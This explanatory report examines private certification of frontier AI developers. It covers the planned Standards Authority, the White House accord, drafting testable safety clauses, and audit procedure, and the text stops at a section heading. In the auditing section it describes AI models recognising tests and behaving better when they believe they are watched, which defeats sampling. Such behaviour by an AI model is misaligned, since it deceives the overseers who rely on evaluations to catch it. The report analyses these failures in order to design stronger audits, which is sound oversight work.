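# Private certification of AI developers' safety standards and the leverage behind it

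## The parts of a certification scheme and where AI stands

Private certification is a way of holding firms to safety rules without relying on a government to enforce them. An independent body checks a firm against a written standard and, if the firm passes, issues a certificate that outsiders can ask to see. This method has long been common in trades such as electrical goods and food. Since the summer of 2026, the largest developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have been discussing a version of it for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

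A certification scheme has four parts. A standard sets out what the firm must do, an audit checks whether the firm does it, and a certificate makes the result known to outsiders. The fourth part is a consequence for a firm without a certificate, such as lost sales or a supplier that refuses to deliver. The loss a firm expects from going without a certificate is the leverage behind the scheme, and for AI most of the difficulty is with this leverage.

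The parts of a certification scheme depend on one another, as the example of an electric kettle shows. A committee writes a standard for how hot the handle may get and what must happen when the kettle boils dry. A laboratory tests a few kettles against it. If they pass, the maker may print the laboratory's mark on the base, and a chain of shops that stocks only marked kettles gives the maker a reason to pay for the mark. Without the standard, two honest laboratories can reach opposite verdicts on the same kettle. Without the audit, the mark is only the maker's word. This is roughly the position with the CE mark in the European Union, where manufacturers of most household appliances can declare conformity themselves without an outside laboratory. Without the certificate, only the maker sees the findings, and shops have no mark to ask for. And if shops will stock unmarked kettles anyway, a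 maker who skips the test comes out ahead by the price of the fee, however good the standard and the audit are.

### Certification and its neighbours

Strictly, certification is a written statement that a developer meets a stated standard, issued by a body independent of the developer. This body, the certifier, can also suspend or withdraw the certificate. The auditor, which may be a separate firm, gathers and tests the evidence on which the certifier decides. In accreditation, a higher body checks that the certifier or auditor is competent and independent.

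Self-assessment lacks the independent body. When a developer publishes its own safety framework and reports that it has followed it, the report may be true, but readers have only the developer's word for it.

In model testing, an evaluator gives a model a set of tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network, and measures how far it gets. An auditor can use the result, but it covers one model under one set of conditions, whereas a certificate covers how a developer behaves. A standard must also set the threshold before a measurement can count as a pass or a fail. The US government already tests models without certification. Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, a CNN report, describes a White House system through which companies can voluntarily submit new models for review up to 30 days before release. The government has published neither the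 eligibility rules nor the procedure, so a customer cannot tell what the review of a model involved.

A state licence is a permission, and a firm that operates without it breaks the law. The state imposes the consequence, so nobody has to persuade customers to care. Australia is moving towards state enforcement, though not necessarily a licence. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate safety and security duties for every frontier AI company that wants to operate there, with a new regulator and "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's note on the plan, points out that the government has yet to publish draft legislation, a start date or the thresholds for which companies it would cover. Mixed forms are also possible, such as California's bill SB 813, which would have the state approve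 private certifiers.

If the state doesn't enforce a certification scheme, someone else has to. When employees do it, the law distinguishes two kinds of pressure. Employees exert primary pressure on their own employer over their own dispute with it, as when a developer's engineers stop work until management lets an auditor in. They exert secondary pressure on a third party to make it stop dealing with their employer. For example, the same engineers might picket a data-centre company until it refuses to rent computers to the developer. US labour law restricts secondary pressure by unions much more than primary pressure, which is a problem for any scheme that depends on customers and suppliers refusing to deal with a developer.

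### From Hassabis's proposal to a planned Standards Authority

The present round of proposals began on 14 July 2026, when Demis Hassabis published an essay on the social network X. Hassabis co-founded Google DeepMind and ran Google's AI work until August, and he remains DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He wrote that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, was "probably only a few short years away" and that the world was not ready for it.

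Hassabis's remedy was a US-led Standards Body. It would vet frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US brokerage firms with the industry's money and under government oversight. The AI industry would likewise fund his body, which would answer to the government, and according to Scripps News he wanted "independent leading technical experts and open-source representatives" on its staff. But FINRA has one feature that is hard to copy by agreement. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so a broker it expels is largely out of business.

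For a few weeks it looked as though the government might supply that feature for AI. Bloomberg reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering a FINRA-like agency that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly called President Trump to advise against it. The White House drafted an executive order but went no further, and accounts of the reason differ slightly. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. 李, writing on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes it to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and adds that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards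 among themselves before it would do more.

The Information first reported in mid-September that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed an AI safety standards body (*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*). On 24 September it reported that the three companies meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

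Nearly everything known about the design comes from The Information's unnamed sources, and Stan notes that her outlet had not verified the report. On the record, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in September that the company had been talking to outside organisations about "potential concrete standards" and would have more to share in the coming months. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that he saw no consensus among the companies on what the standards should be.

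李 lists the tasks that the planners have in mind. The Authority would support third-party testing before a model's release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, work out how the laboratories should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and set up a system for qualifying independent auditors. The last task is accreditation, because the Authority would vouch for the people who inspect developers. None of the tasks amounts to certification, since the reports do not describe a certificate that a developer would hold and could lose. The working group had also not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but part of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

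No launch has been confirmed as of 4 December 2026, but this is no sign of trouble, since the companies' own target runs into the new year. The membership is also unsettled. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are the founders. The names under discussion for the leading posts included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, though the working group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Meta and many developers of open-source models, whose weights anyone can download, would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. They could come under the standards later if their models crossed a capability threshold set by the Authority.

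Nobody has said what would happen to a developer that failed the Authority's tests, and Stan reports that the Authority's enforcement powers remain undefined. A body modeled on FINRA without FINRA's legal footing could expel a member, but the expelled developer could keep training and selling models as before unless someone outside the Authority stopped dealing with it because of the expulsion.

### The cartel charge

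On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the laboratories to cooperate on slowing development down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. The sharpest attack on the idea came on 13 September from a competitor, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere. Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* does not deny that AI needs guardrails, but it disputes who should write them. Gomez argues that a few dominant companies are using fear to get competition rules bent in their favour so that they can dictate terms to everyone else, and he considers "cartel" the accurate word for this.

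Gomez offers two precedents. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings for its capital rules, so it gave official standing to three rating firms, but it never published criteria for a fourth to qualify. Bond issuers paid for the ratings. Twenty-five years later, by his count, there were still three firms, and they went on to give top grades to the subprime mortgage securities at the centre of the financial crisis. The second precedent is the antitrust waiver that European car makers obtained in 1985 by arguing that modern cars were so complex and safety-critical that their makers had to control who sold and serviced them.

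The ratings story simplifies a crisis with many causes, but it is instructive for anyone designing a certificate. The consequence was strong because a regulator's rules depended on the grade, but the audit failed. The graders relied on fees from the firms they graded, and the closed list protected them from newcomers who might have graded more strictly. Leverage does not make a certificate true, and it increases the damage when the certificate is false. Gomez has an interest in this, since Cohere sells to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries, which might one day insist on a certificate designed by Cohere's larger rivals.

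None of the three companies appears to have answered him directly. The nearest thing to a reply concerns the limited waiver that Anthropic had proposed so that companies could coordinate on safety without antitrust risk. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the three did not need it to work together. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took the same position in response to Amodei. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes him as welcoming a federal framework but adding that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption".

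This answers half of the charge. A group that asks for no exemption remains subject to antitrust law, and four subscribers to AI services have already sued over the alleged agreement to slow down. But the industry is not united on forgoing an exemption. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, a request the administration called "moat-digging". The other half of the charge, about who gets to write the rules, still holds. Under the reported plan, open-source developers could be bound by thresholds that three of their competitors had set, and 李 reports that some people in the industry fear this. Hassabis's original design was less open to this objection than the version that survived, because it included open-source representatives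 on the staff and government oversight.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after the report on the Standards Authority, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It is broader than the planned Authority in one respect, because the two companies whose chiefs had opposed new oversight signed it.

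The National Law Review describes four layers of control. Each company is to run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as the developer intends) during training and use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to models that get into technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work. At the top, an independent board committee receives the internal and external reports and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

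The outside auditor is the part of the accord that goes beyond self-assessment, but the accord gives few details about it. It sets no qualifications for auditors, no test of their independence and no method for them to follow. Each company picks and pays its own auditor. The auditor's report goes to the company's board, and no one has to publish it. There is no government certification process, no supervising agency and no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding, although its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

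A White House task force on AI adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and met the accord's signatories on 3 December to set deadlines. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place by 31 December 2026. The companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the same day. Even with these deadlines, the accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes the news site Semafor.

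Oddly, the auditor arrives a month before the deadline for the standards an auditor would normally check against. The standards are also "internal", and the White House's wording leaves it unclear whether the six companies will share one set or each write their own. If each company writes its own, clean reports on different companies could not be compared, and a buyer would learn little from any of them.

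### What a developer loses without a certificate

Very little of a certification scheme exists for AI at present. Neither the accord nor the reported plan for the Standards Authority provides for a certificate that a developer could fail to get. King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December, with executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and others present. The principles ask developers and deployers to share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but The National reports that they are not meant to shape a future regulatory system.

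The best candidate for a consequence is indirect. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* discusses the suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break their commitments, because they made them in public. The think tank regards this as real enforcement within a voluntary scheme. It may be, but companies would be punished for breaking a promise, not for failing to meet the standard. A signatory that hired an auditor, received a damning report and began fixing the faults would have broken no promise. A developer that never signed would have no promise to break, so on this theory a careless company would be safest making no commitments.

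A certification scheme needs the opposite, which is for developers outside it to be worse off than those inside. AI does not yet have an equivalent of the shop that refuses to stock an unmarked kettle. Neither the accord nor the reported plan commits any customer, supplier, insurer or employee to turning away an uncertified developer.

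## Negotiating a standard an auditor can test

A customer who wants to turn away unsafe AI developers needs a rule that an outsider can show has been broken. Some of the rules developers have published for themselves don't allow this. OpenAI released the results of its biological-risk tests for o1-preview, a 2024 model, and an independent analyst praised the release. But Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* recounts that the analyst could not tell from the tests whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of "high risk", and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. An auditor applying that definition could not have reached a verdict.

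Whether a standard avoids such wording depends partly on who negotiates it. The negotiation can be among developers, between employees and their employer, or between buyers and sellers. An open committee can include all of these groups.

### Who sits at the table

Developers can make promises to one another that no outsider can obtain, such as to test each other's models, report accidents to each other, or stop a dangerous line of work if their rivals stop too. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes an early attempt at mutual testing in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal evaluations on the other's models. They used only models that were already public, so these tests could not have caught a problem before release.

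The main attraction of these talks is that each developer can promise to act only if the others do. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, published an open letter asking every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) attributes this to the laboratories' lack of confidence that others would follow. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Any important rival can block such a conditional promise by refusing to join, and US antitrust law may also forbid it. Developers negotiating without outsiders are also unlikely to propose terms that would embarrass all of them, such as publishing every failed test.

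Employees know what happens inside a company long before a release, but they bargain over the issues they care about. The UK staff of Google DeepMind voted to unionise in May 2026 because they objected to the military use of Google's AI. This was a first for a frontier AI company, according to Lovely in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. At Meta, more than 1,600 workers signed a petition against a programme that collects data on their computer use to train AI models. Bansal (2026) describes both campaigns in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*. Both grievances are far from a demand for a threshold that a model must pass. When more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta raised the pace of AI development in July, they addressed the US government and not their employers, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,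 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. An employer can refuse to negotiate unless the law obliges it to bargain, and a deal with one employer does not bind its rivals.

A buyer can write into a contract anything the seller will accept, including test reports and a right to inspect, but it will mostly ask for protection against its own losses. A bank cares whether a model leaks its customers' data, but has little reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help a stranger build a weapon. Some buyers press for weaker terms, and if one seller refuses, they can go to another. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused a Pentagon contract that lacked guarantees against the military using its models for domestic mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. The Trump administration labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Google and six other companies accepted terms that allow "any lawful use", Lovely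 reports.

Another possibility, suggested in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, is a professional body comparable to the American Medical Association that could prohibit its members from building unsafe AI. AI researchers currently have no such body, and an auditor would find "unsafe" as hard to test as "high risk".

### The case for an open committee

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue for standards that industry, academics and civil society write together in an open process and firms adopt voluntarily. Much of the internet runs on standards like these. They accept that the arrangement has faults, but ask whether government regulation would do better.

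Advocates of private certification think government regulation would do worse, mainly because regulators know less than the people building the technology and take longer to correct mistakes. European lawmakers spent more than a year drafting the AI Act around systems with a single use, then had to overhaul the draft after ChatGPT appeared. California's bill SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A few months after the governor vetoed it, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched advanced Western models with considerably less computation. The California example is weaker than it looks, since a private committee might well have picked the same threshold, though it could have changed it sooner.

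But committees can also act too early. In the 1980s the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) designed a complete set of network protocols in advance, with the backing of many governments. The protocols that came into wide use were instead from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which judged working implementations before it approved anything. Mueller and Yoo conclude that standards should follow practice. They acknowledge that in AI safety this leaves the public bearing the risk while the committee waits for a test with a track record.

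Nothing compels a firm to adopt the resulting standard. Mueller and Yoo rely on the threat of regulation, public anger at firms that choose a laxer standard, and courts that may treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care. In the United States, the threat of regulation looks weaker now that the White House has dropped its plan for a FINRA-like agency.

### Rules that their authors already meet

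Critics object that the largest firms will write rules they already meet and leave their competitors with the cost. Aidan Gomez's cartel charge is one version of this objection, and Mueller and Yoo concede much of the objection. A large firm can steer a standard so that it raises smaller rivals' costs, and can employ full-time specialists to answer every proposal. A charity may have the right to attend meetings but lack the staff to do so.

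Developers have been eager to draft rules. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal AI rules on 2 June 2026, one day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). By September, ABC News was asking what Anthropic and OpenAI had to gain from their warnings about AI safety (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026).

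A rule's wording is a better guide to its quality than the motive behind it. Anthropic has proposed a transparency law with suggested cut-offs of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending. An auditor could check these cut-offs against a company's accounts, and they would spare start-ups, the opposite of what critics usually allege. A covered developer would have to publish a framework for assessing and mitigating "unreasonable risk", which Anthropic had already done voluntarily. An auditor could confirm that the framework exists, but not that the remaining risk is reasonable.

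Drafters can check for capture by applying each clause to every existing developer and seeing who would fail today. If the companies that wrote the draft all pass and only their competitors fail, the threshold needs an independent justification. It may have one, since a rule that codifies good practice can bind careless firms and stop careful ones from backsliding. It's harder to defend requiring a measurement that only one company's software can produce, or paperwork that only a large compliance department can complete.

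Mueller and Yoo's remedy is to require consensus within each group on a committee separately. Standards bodies usually work by consensus, which ISO defines as general agreement without "sustained opposition" from any important part of the interests concerned. If civil society groups make up 15% of a committee and most of them object to a clause, the chair could still declare consensus, provided nearly everyone else agrees and the committee has made a real effort to meet the objection. Under Mueller and Yoo's rule, the chair could not do so until the civil society groups reached consensus among themselves.

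That would stop developers from forcing through a clause that suits them, but it would also let them veto any clause that requires more than they already do. The committee might therefore produce a fair standard with very little in it.

### What employees propose to bargain for

Employees have become more specific about what they want from a developer. In 2024 the "Right to Warn" letter asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company, and to create an anonymous channel for raising concerns about risk (TechRepublic). Those demands were meant to protect employees who speak up. The people organising AI employees in late 2026 also want commitments about how the company itself behaves.

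One demand is that the company hire independent evaluators with employee-level access by a fixed date. An auditor can easily check the date, but "employee-level" is harder to test because access varies among employees. The clause would have to specify access to unreleased models, training logs, and internal discussions of test results.

Another demand is that the company disclose how it allocates its computing power and the information outsiders need to judge how fast AI is automating AI research. Some of this is routine to record. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists what a company could disclose before a large training run, including the start and end dates, the expected computation, the expected capability level and whether the model will approach a risk threshold. Allocation is easier to fudge because some work serves more than one purpose.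 Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, and the company decides whether to count the computing power as safety or product work.

Organisers also mention the staffing of safety teams. The company could meet a simple headcount requirement by renaming existing jobs. A better clause would specify the tasks, the seniority of the people who do them and how long the company has to fill a vacancy.

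These demands may strengthen the employees' legal position, because staffing, audits and protection for whistleblowers can all count as working conditions. Colleagues who don't worry about catastrophe may also support them, since the automation of AI research threatens the researchers' own jobs. An employer might welcome some of the pressure, because a chief executive's promise of restraint is more believable if the staff can enforce it.

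Organisers suggest that staff at different developers refuse the same work, because bargaining with one employer is limited. Researchers at OpenAI could decline to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, on condition that researchers at Anthropic also decline. The staff would then be making the same kind of conditional promise as the developers.

Some employees favour a pledge to resign, but resignation has mostly been an individual act so far. Fortune (2026) reported that when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" and that Anthropic's were "locked in a race to get there first". Such a departure can attract attention, but it usually comes after the company has made its decision, and the person who leaves gives up any further influence.

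Under a joint pledge, employees would agree on red lines and promise to resign together if the company crossed one. An outside party would hold the signatures and tell the company only how many there were, so the company would know how many employees it could lose before it acted. The outside party might also decide whether the company had crossed a line.

The pledge is only as believable as the signatories' willingness to resign. Many of them would forfeit unvested shares worth millions of dollars, and those on work visas could lose the right to stay in the country, so they won't resign over a minor lapse. But if only an extreme event would breach the standard, resignations may come too late to change anything. The employer would also study the wording for ways to continue without technically breaching the standard.

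### A trigger, a duty and a way to resume

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out a fuller design in 2023, for developers instead of employees. Felstead summarises it in five steps:

1. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
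4. The developers analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only when the precautions reach set safety thresholds.

A failed test requires the developer and its rivals to pause until the safety thresholds are met. Because rivals stop as well, a developer loses less ground by admitting a failure. But the shared pause also tempts a developer that has fallen behind to fail a test, since that would hold up the leaders.

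Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the voluntary version, developers promise nothing and pause under public pressure. Under a pausing agreement, they sign a contract with one another to have a third party run the tests, to report failures and to pause. With a mutual auditor, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor and promises to pause whenever the auditor reports a failure by that developer or a competitor. In the last version, the law requires developers to pause, which also removes the antitrust risk.

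The mutual auditor would have to keep every developer as a client. Auditing is profitable, so competitors would enter the market, and developers could move to the most lenient one. If one auditor then found a failure, only its own clients would have to halt, unless the auditors had an agreement with each other.

The scheme is hard to use as a testable standard mainly because of the phrase "similar models". If it means models of the same general design, one failure could halt nearly the whole industry. If it means models with the same dangerous capability, a competitor must run the test before it knows whether to pause. Only the second reading is workable, but it turns the automatic pause into a duty to test by a deadline.

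Anthropic has said that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates" (Felstead). The five steps don't specify an adjudicator, but a mutual auditor could serve as one. The duty could fall short of a complete stop. The Institute for Progress proposes that once automated AI research crosses a risk threshold, companies should have incentives to move people and computing power into safety work or into spreading existing AI. Developers might accept this more readily than a pause, but an auditor would have to decide what counts as safety work.

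### Turning a promise into a clause

"We test models thoroughly before release" is a typical promise, but no auditor could catch a developer breaking it. The table shows one part of that promise, testing whether a model could break into computer networks, rewritten as a clause. The computation threshold comes from SB 1047, and the other numbers are illustrative.

| Part | First draft |
|---|---|
| Scope | Every new model that the developer trains with more than 10²⁶ operations |
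| Measure | An outside evaluator gives the model 100 simulated company networks and counts how many it breaks into |
| Threshold | The model passes if it breaks into fewer than 20 |
| Evidence | The developer sends the certifier the evaluator's signed report |
| Deadline | The report arrives 14 days before public release |
| Exception | The developer may release an urgent security fix without a test |
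| Remedy | If the developer releases an untested or failing model, the certifier suspends the certificate until the model passes |

Two auditors would now reach the same verdict on the same facts. But suppose a developer wants to sell a model that can break into about a quarter of such networks.

A developer could avoid the test altogether by continuing to train a model that passed last year, so that nothing it sells is "new". Mueller and Yoo note that methods such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers can raise its capability sharply without extra training computation. The developer could also avoid a "public release" by using the model in-house and leasing it to a few large clients under confidential contracts. Or it could fix a small bug and ship the whole model as an urgent security update.

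A developer that does take the test can lower the score without making the model any less capable. It might submit a version that refuses to attack networks, then sell a version without the refusals. It might give the evaluator one dollar's worth of computing per network when a customer could spend a hundred dollars.

The developer could also repeat the test until the model passes. A model with a one-in-four chance of breaking into each network, independent of the others, has about a 10% chance of breaking into fewer than 20 out of 100. If the developer pays for ten separate runs, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The first draft lets the developer submit the passing report and discard the rest.

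A repaired clause closes these routes:

| Part | Repaired text |
|---|---|
| Scope | Every model, new or updated, that anyone outside the team building it uses, including the developer's own staff and private clients, if its training, counting all earlier versions, took more than 10²⁶ operations or if it matches such a model on a short screening test |
| Measure | The evaluator tests the most capable version in use, with refusals switched off and as much computing per network as the heaviest customer can buy, on networks the developer has not seen |
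| Threshold | The model passes if it breaks into fewer than 20 networks on average over five runs, each with 100 fresh networks; the certifier reviews the number every six months |
| Evidence | The developer registers each run before it starts, and the evaluator sends the certifier the full logs of all of them, including abandoned runs |
| Deadline | The logs arrive 14 days before the first use outside the building team, and again after any further training |
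| Exception | The developer may fix a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, if it tells the certifier the same day and completes the test within 14 days |
| Remedy | The developer withdraws the model from all users within 48 hours, and the certifier publishes the suspension and allows a new test only after a documented change to the model |

With five runs that all count, the same model's chance of passing by luck falls below 1%.

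The repair is unfair to a developer whose safeguards work, because testing with refusals switched off gives no credit for them. The clause could also let a developer pass if outside specialists try to break the safeguards for a fixed number of hours and fail. The parties would then have more details to negotiate, starting with who picks the specialists.

Even then, a determined developer will find a gap the drafters missed. The drafters could add a general ban on arranging a test so that it understates what users can do with the model. Such a ban covers tricks nobody has thought of yet, but because it depends on the certifier's judgement, and two certifiers might disagree, it works best as a supplement to the numbers.

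The words "including the developer's own staff" would probably be the hardest to keep in the text. Customers have little reason to ask for them, and developers have an obvious reason to remove them, because the words would delay the company's use of new models in its own research. Employees who work with an unreleased model every day are the most likely to insist on them and would also be the first to notice a breach.

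## Auditing a developer and deciding on the certificate

When a developer that has signed the clause on network attacks wants its certificate, an auditor has to establish whether the model in the test report is the one that staff and customers use, whether the developer registered every run, and whether anyone used the model before the logs arrived. The auditor can learn some of this from documents, but the engineers may be the only people who know the rest.

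There is no settled procedure for auditing an AI developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest proposal, which borrows from audits in finance, aviation and information security. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and stand to gain if audits become common, but they are frank about what audits can't yet do.

### From scope to findings

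The developer and the auditor first agree in writing on what the audit covers. If the scope is too narrow, the report can mislead readers even if every sentence in it is true. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen. The auditor may examine the flagship product while the developer runs a riskier model internally. The developer may loosen a filter or add a tool after the test. Components that are safe alone may be dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat helps with them as part of an automated agent. And the developer may guard its customer login well but keep the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, on a poorly protected server.

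Their remedy is to audit the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. For the network clause, the auditor would start from a list of every model in use and ask how the company knows the list is complete. The contract should also let the auditor widen the scope if something unexpected turns up.

The auditor next needs access to the model itself, including a version with its refusals switched off, to see what users could do if the safeguards failed. Logs show what the model did in actual use. The auditor can also check records of computing power against the training runs the company declared. If those runs account for only 80% of the computing used for training, the rest may have gone into an undisclosed model. Interviews show whether people follow the written rules. For example, a policy may require a senior manager to approve every early release, but an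 engineer can tell the auditor that the manager approves them all without reading them.

Developers worry about leaks, but auditors can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises and devices, under confidentiality agreements with penalties for a breach. Companies preparing a merger already let small, separate teams read their secrets in this way. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may, so that developers gain nothing by hiding a bad log.

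In the testing stage, the auditor repeats some of the developer's tests to check the results, then runs others that the developer has never seen. Writing down the pass mark beforehand stops both sides from adjusting it afterwards. The auditor also has to confirm that the tested model is the one in use.

Evaluators rarely get enough time for all this. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological dangers, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release and received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut the scope of its work. An evaluator that depends on the developer's goodwill for access can do little else, because the developer can release the model on schedule without the evaluation.

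The auditor then writes up the findings, along with the scope, the exclusions and the reasons for each conclusion. The developer sees a draft so that it can correct factual errors and add missing evidence. The auditor should record the developer's objections but make the final decision on the conclusions.

### What a random sample can catch

No auditor can read every log of a large developer, so most of the evidence comes from samples. Suppose 1% of logged runs break a rule and the auditor recognises every breach. A single random run is then clean with probability 0.99, and *n* random runs are all clean with probability 0.99ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one breach is

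1 − 0.99ⁿ

which comes to about 63% for 100 runs and 95% for 300.

A clean sample of 300 runs therefore supports the claim that fewer than about 1% of runs break the rule, but not that none do. A company whose agents complete a million runs a day could pass this check with thousands of breaches daily. If even one breach in 10,000 runs is too many, the auditor needs about 30,000 clean runs for the same confidence. People can't read that many closely, so software has to check most of them, and it will miss some breaches. If it detects only half, the auditor needs twice as many runs.

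The calculation doesn't hold if the developer picks the sample. If every breach comes from an agent that the research department uses, and the developer hands over 300 logs from its customer chatbot, the auditor will find no breaches, whatever probability the formula gives. An honest developer might do this because the chatbot logs are the easiest to export. The auditor should therefore check an index of all runs against the computing records, then draw the sample from it at random.

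A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of real runs but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. The breach rate under test is then 0.1%, and 300 tests have only a 26% chance of catching a breach. More tests would help a little, but no number would be enough if the model recognised them all. In an open statement quoted by NPR, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that models have become so aware of their situation that developers are losing the ability to evaluate them in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, is less pessimistic. He sees fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of any long-term goal, though he also doubts how far test results carry over to other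 settings.

Logs from ordinary use are better evidence of a model's behaviour than staged tests, if the auditor chooses which logs to examine. But logs can't show how the model would respond to misuse that users haven't yet tried, so the auditor also needs staged tests.

### Correction, decision and appeal

Audits usually find faults, but most don't justify refusing a certificate. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems, distinguishes minor faults from major ones that put the whole system in doubt. A certifier can accept a plan for fixing a minor fault, but it must verify that a major one has been fixed before granting the certificate. A late report might count as minor under the network clause, but an unregistered test run would have to count as major because it undermines the result of every other run.

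ISO's standard requires the certifier to leave the final decision to people who took no part in the audit. The rule is sensible for AI too, because an auditor may spend months beside a developer's engineers and hope to work for the developer one day.

ISO's standard requires a full audit every three years, with surveillance by the certifier at least once a year in between. This schedule suits a factory better than an AI developer, which can change a model's filters in an afternoon. Brundage and colleagues would set the frequency of each check according to how quickly the thing being checked can change. Auditors would review the company's decision-making once or twice a year and examine each new release or serious incident as it happened, while software would monitor the model's behaviour continuously. The certificate would specify the model version, the safety settings and how users access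 the model. If any of these changed materially, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower grade until someone had reviewed the change.

Nobody has yet agreed on what counts as a material change. The network clause requires a new test after any further training, but a developer could give an old model a new hacking tool without training it, and the clause would not require a test. If every software update counted, a certificate might lapse in less than a week.

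Suspension has no effect without publicity. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, argues that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Bogen wants a duty to fix deficiencies and channels for telling outsiders about failed checks. A certifier can write both into its contract, but a developer willing to give up the certificate can end the contract.

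A suspended developer should be able to appeal to people who had no part in the audit or the decision. The certifier must also decide whether the suspension stays in force during the appeal. If filing an appeal lifts the suspension, every developer will appeal, since the first weeks after a release are valuable. If the suspension stays in force, a mistaken one may cost the developer sales that it never recovers. The better compromise is probably to keep the suspension in force and have a standing panel rule on the appeal within days.

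### Four levels of assurance

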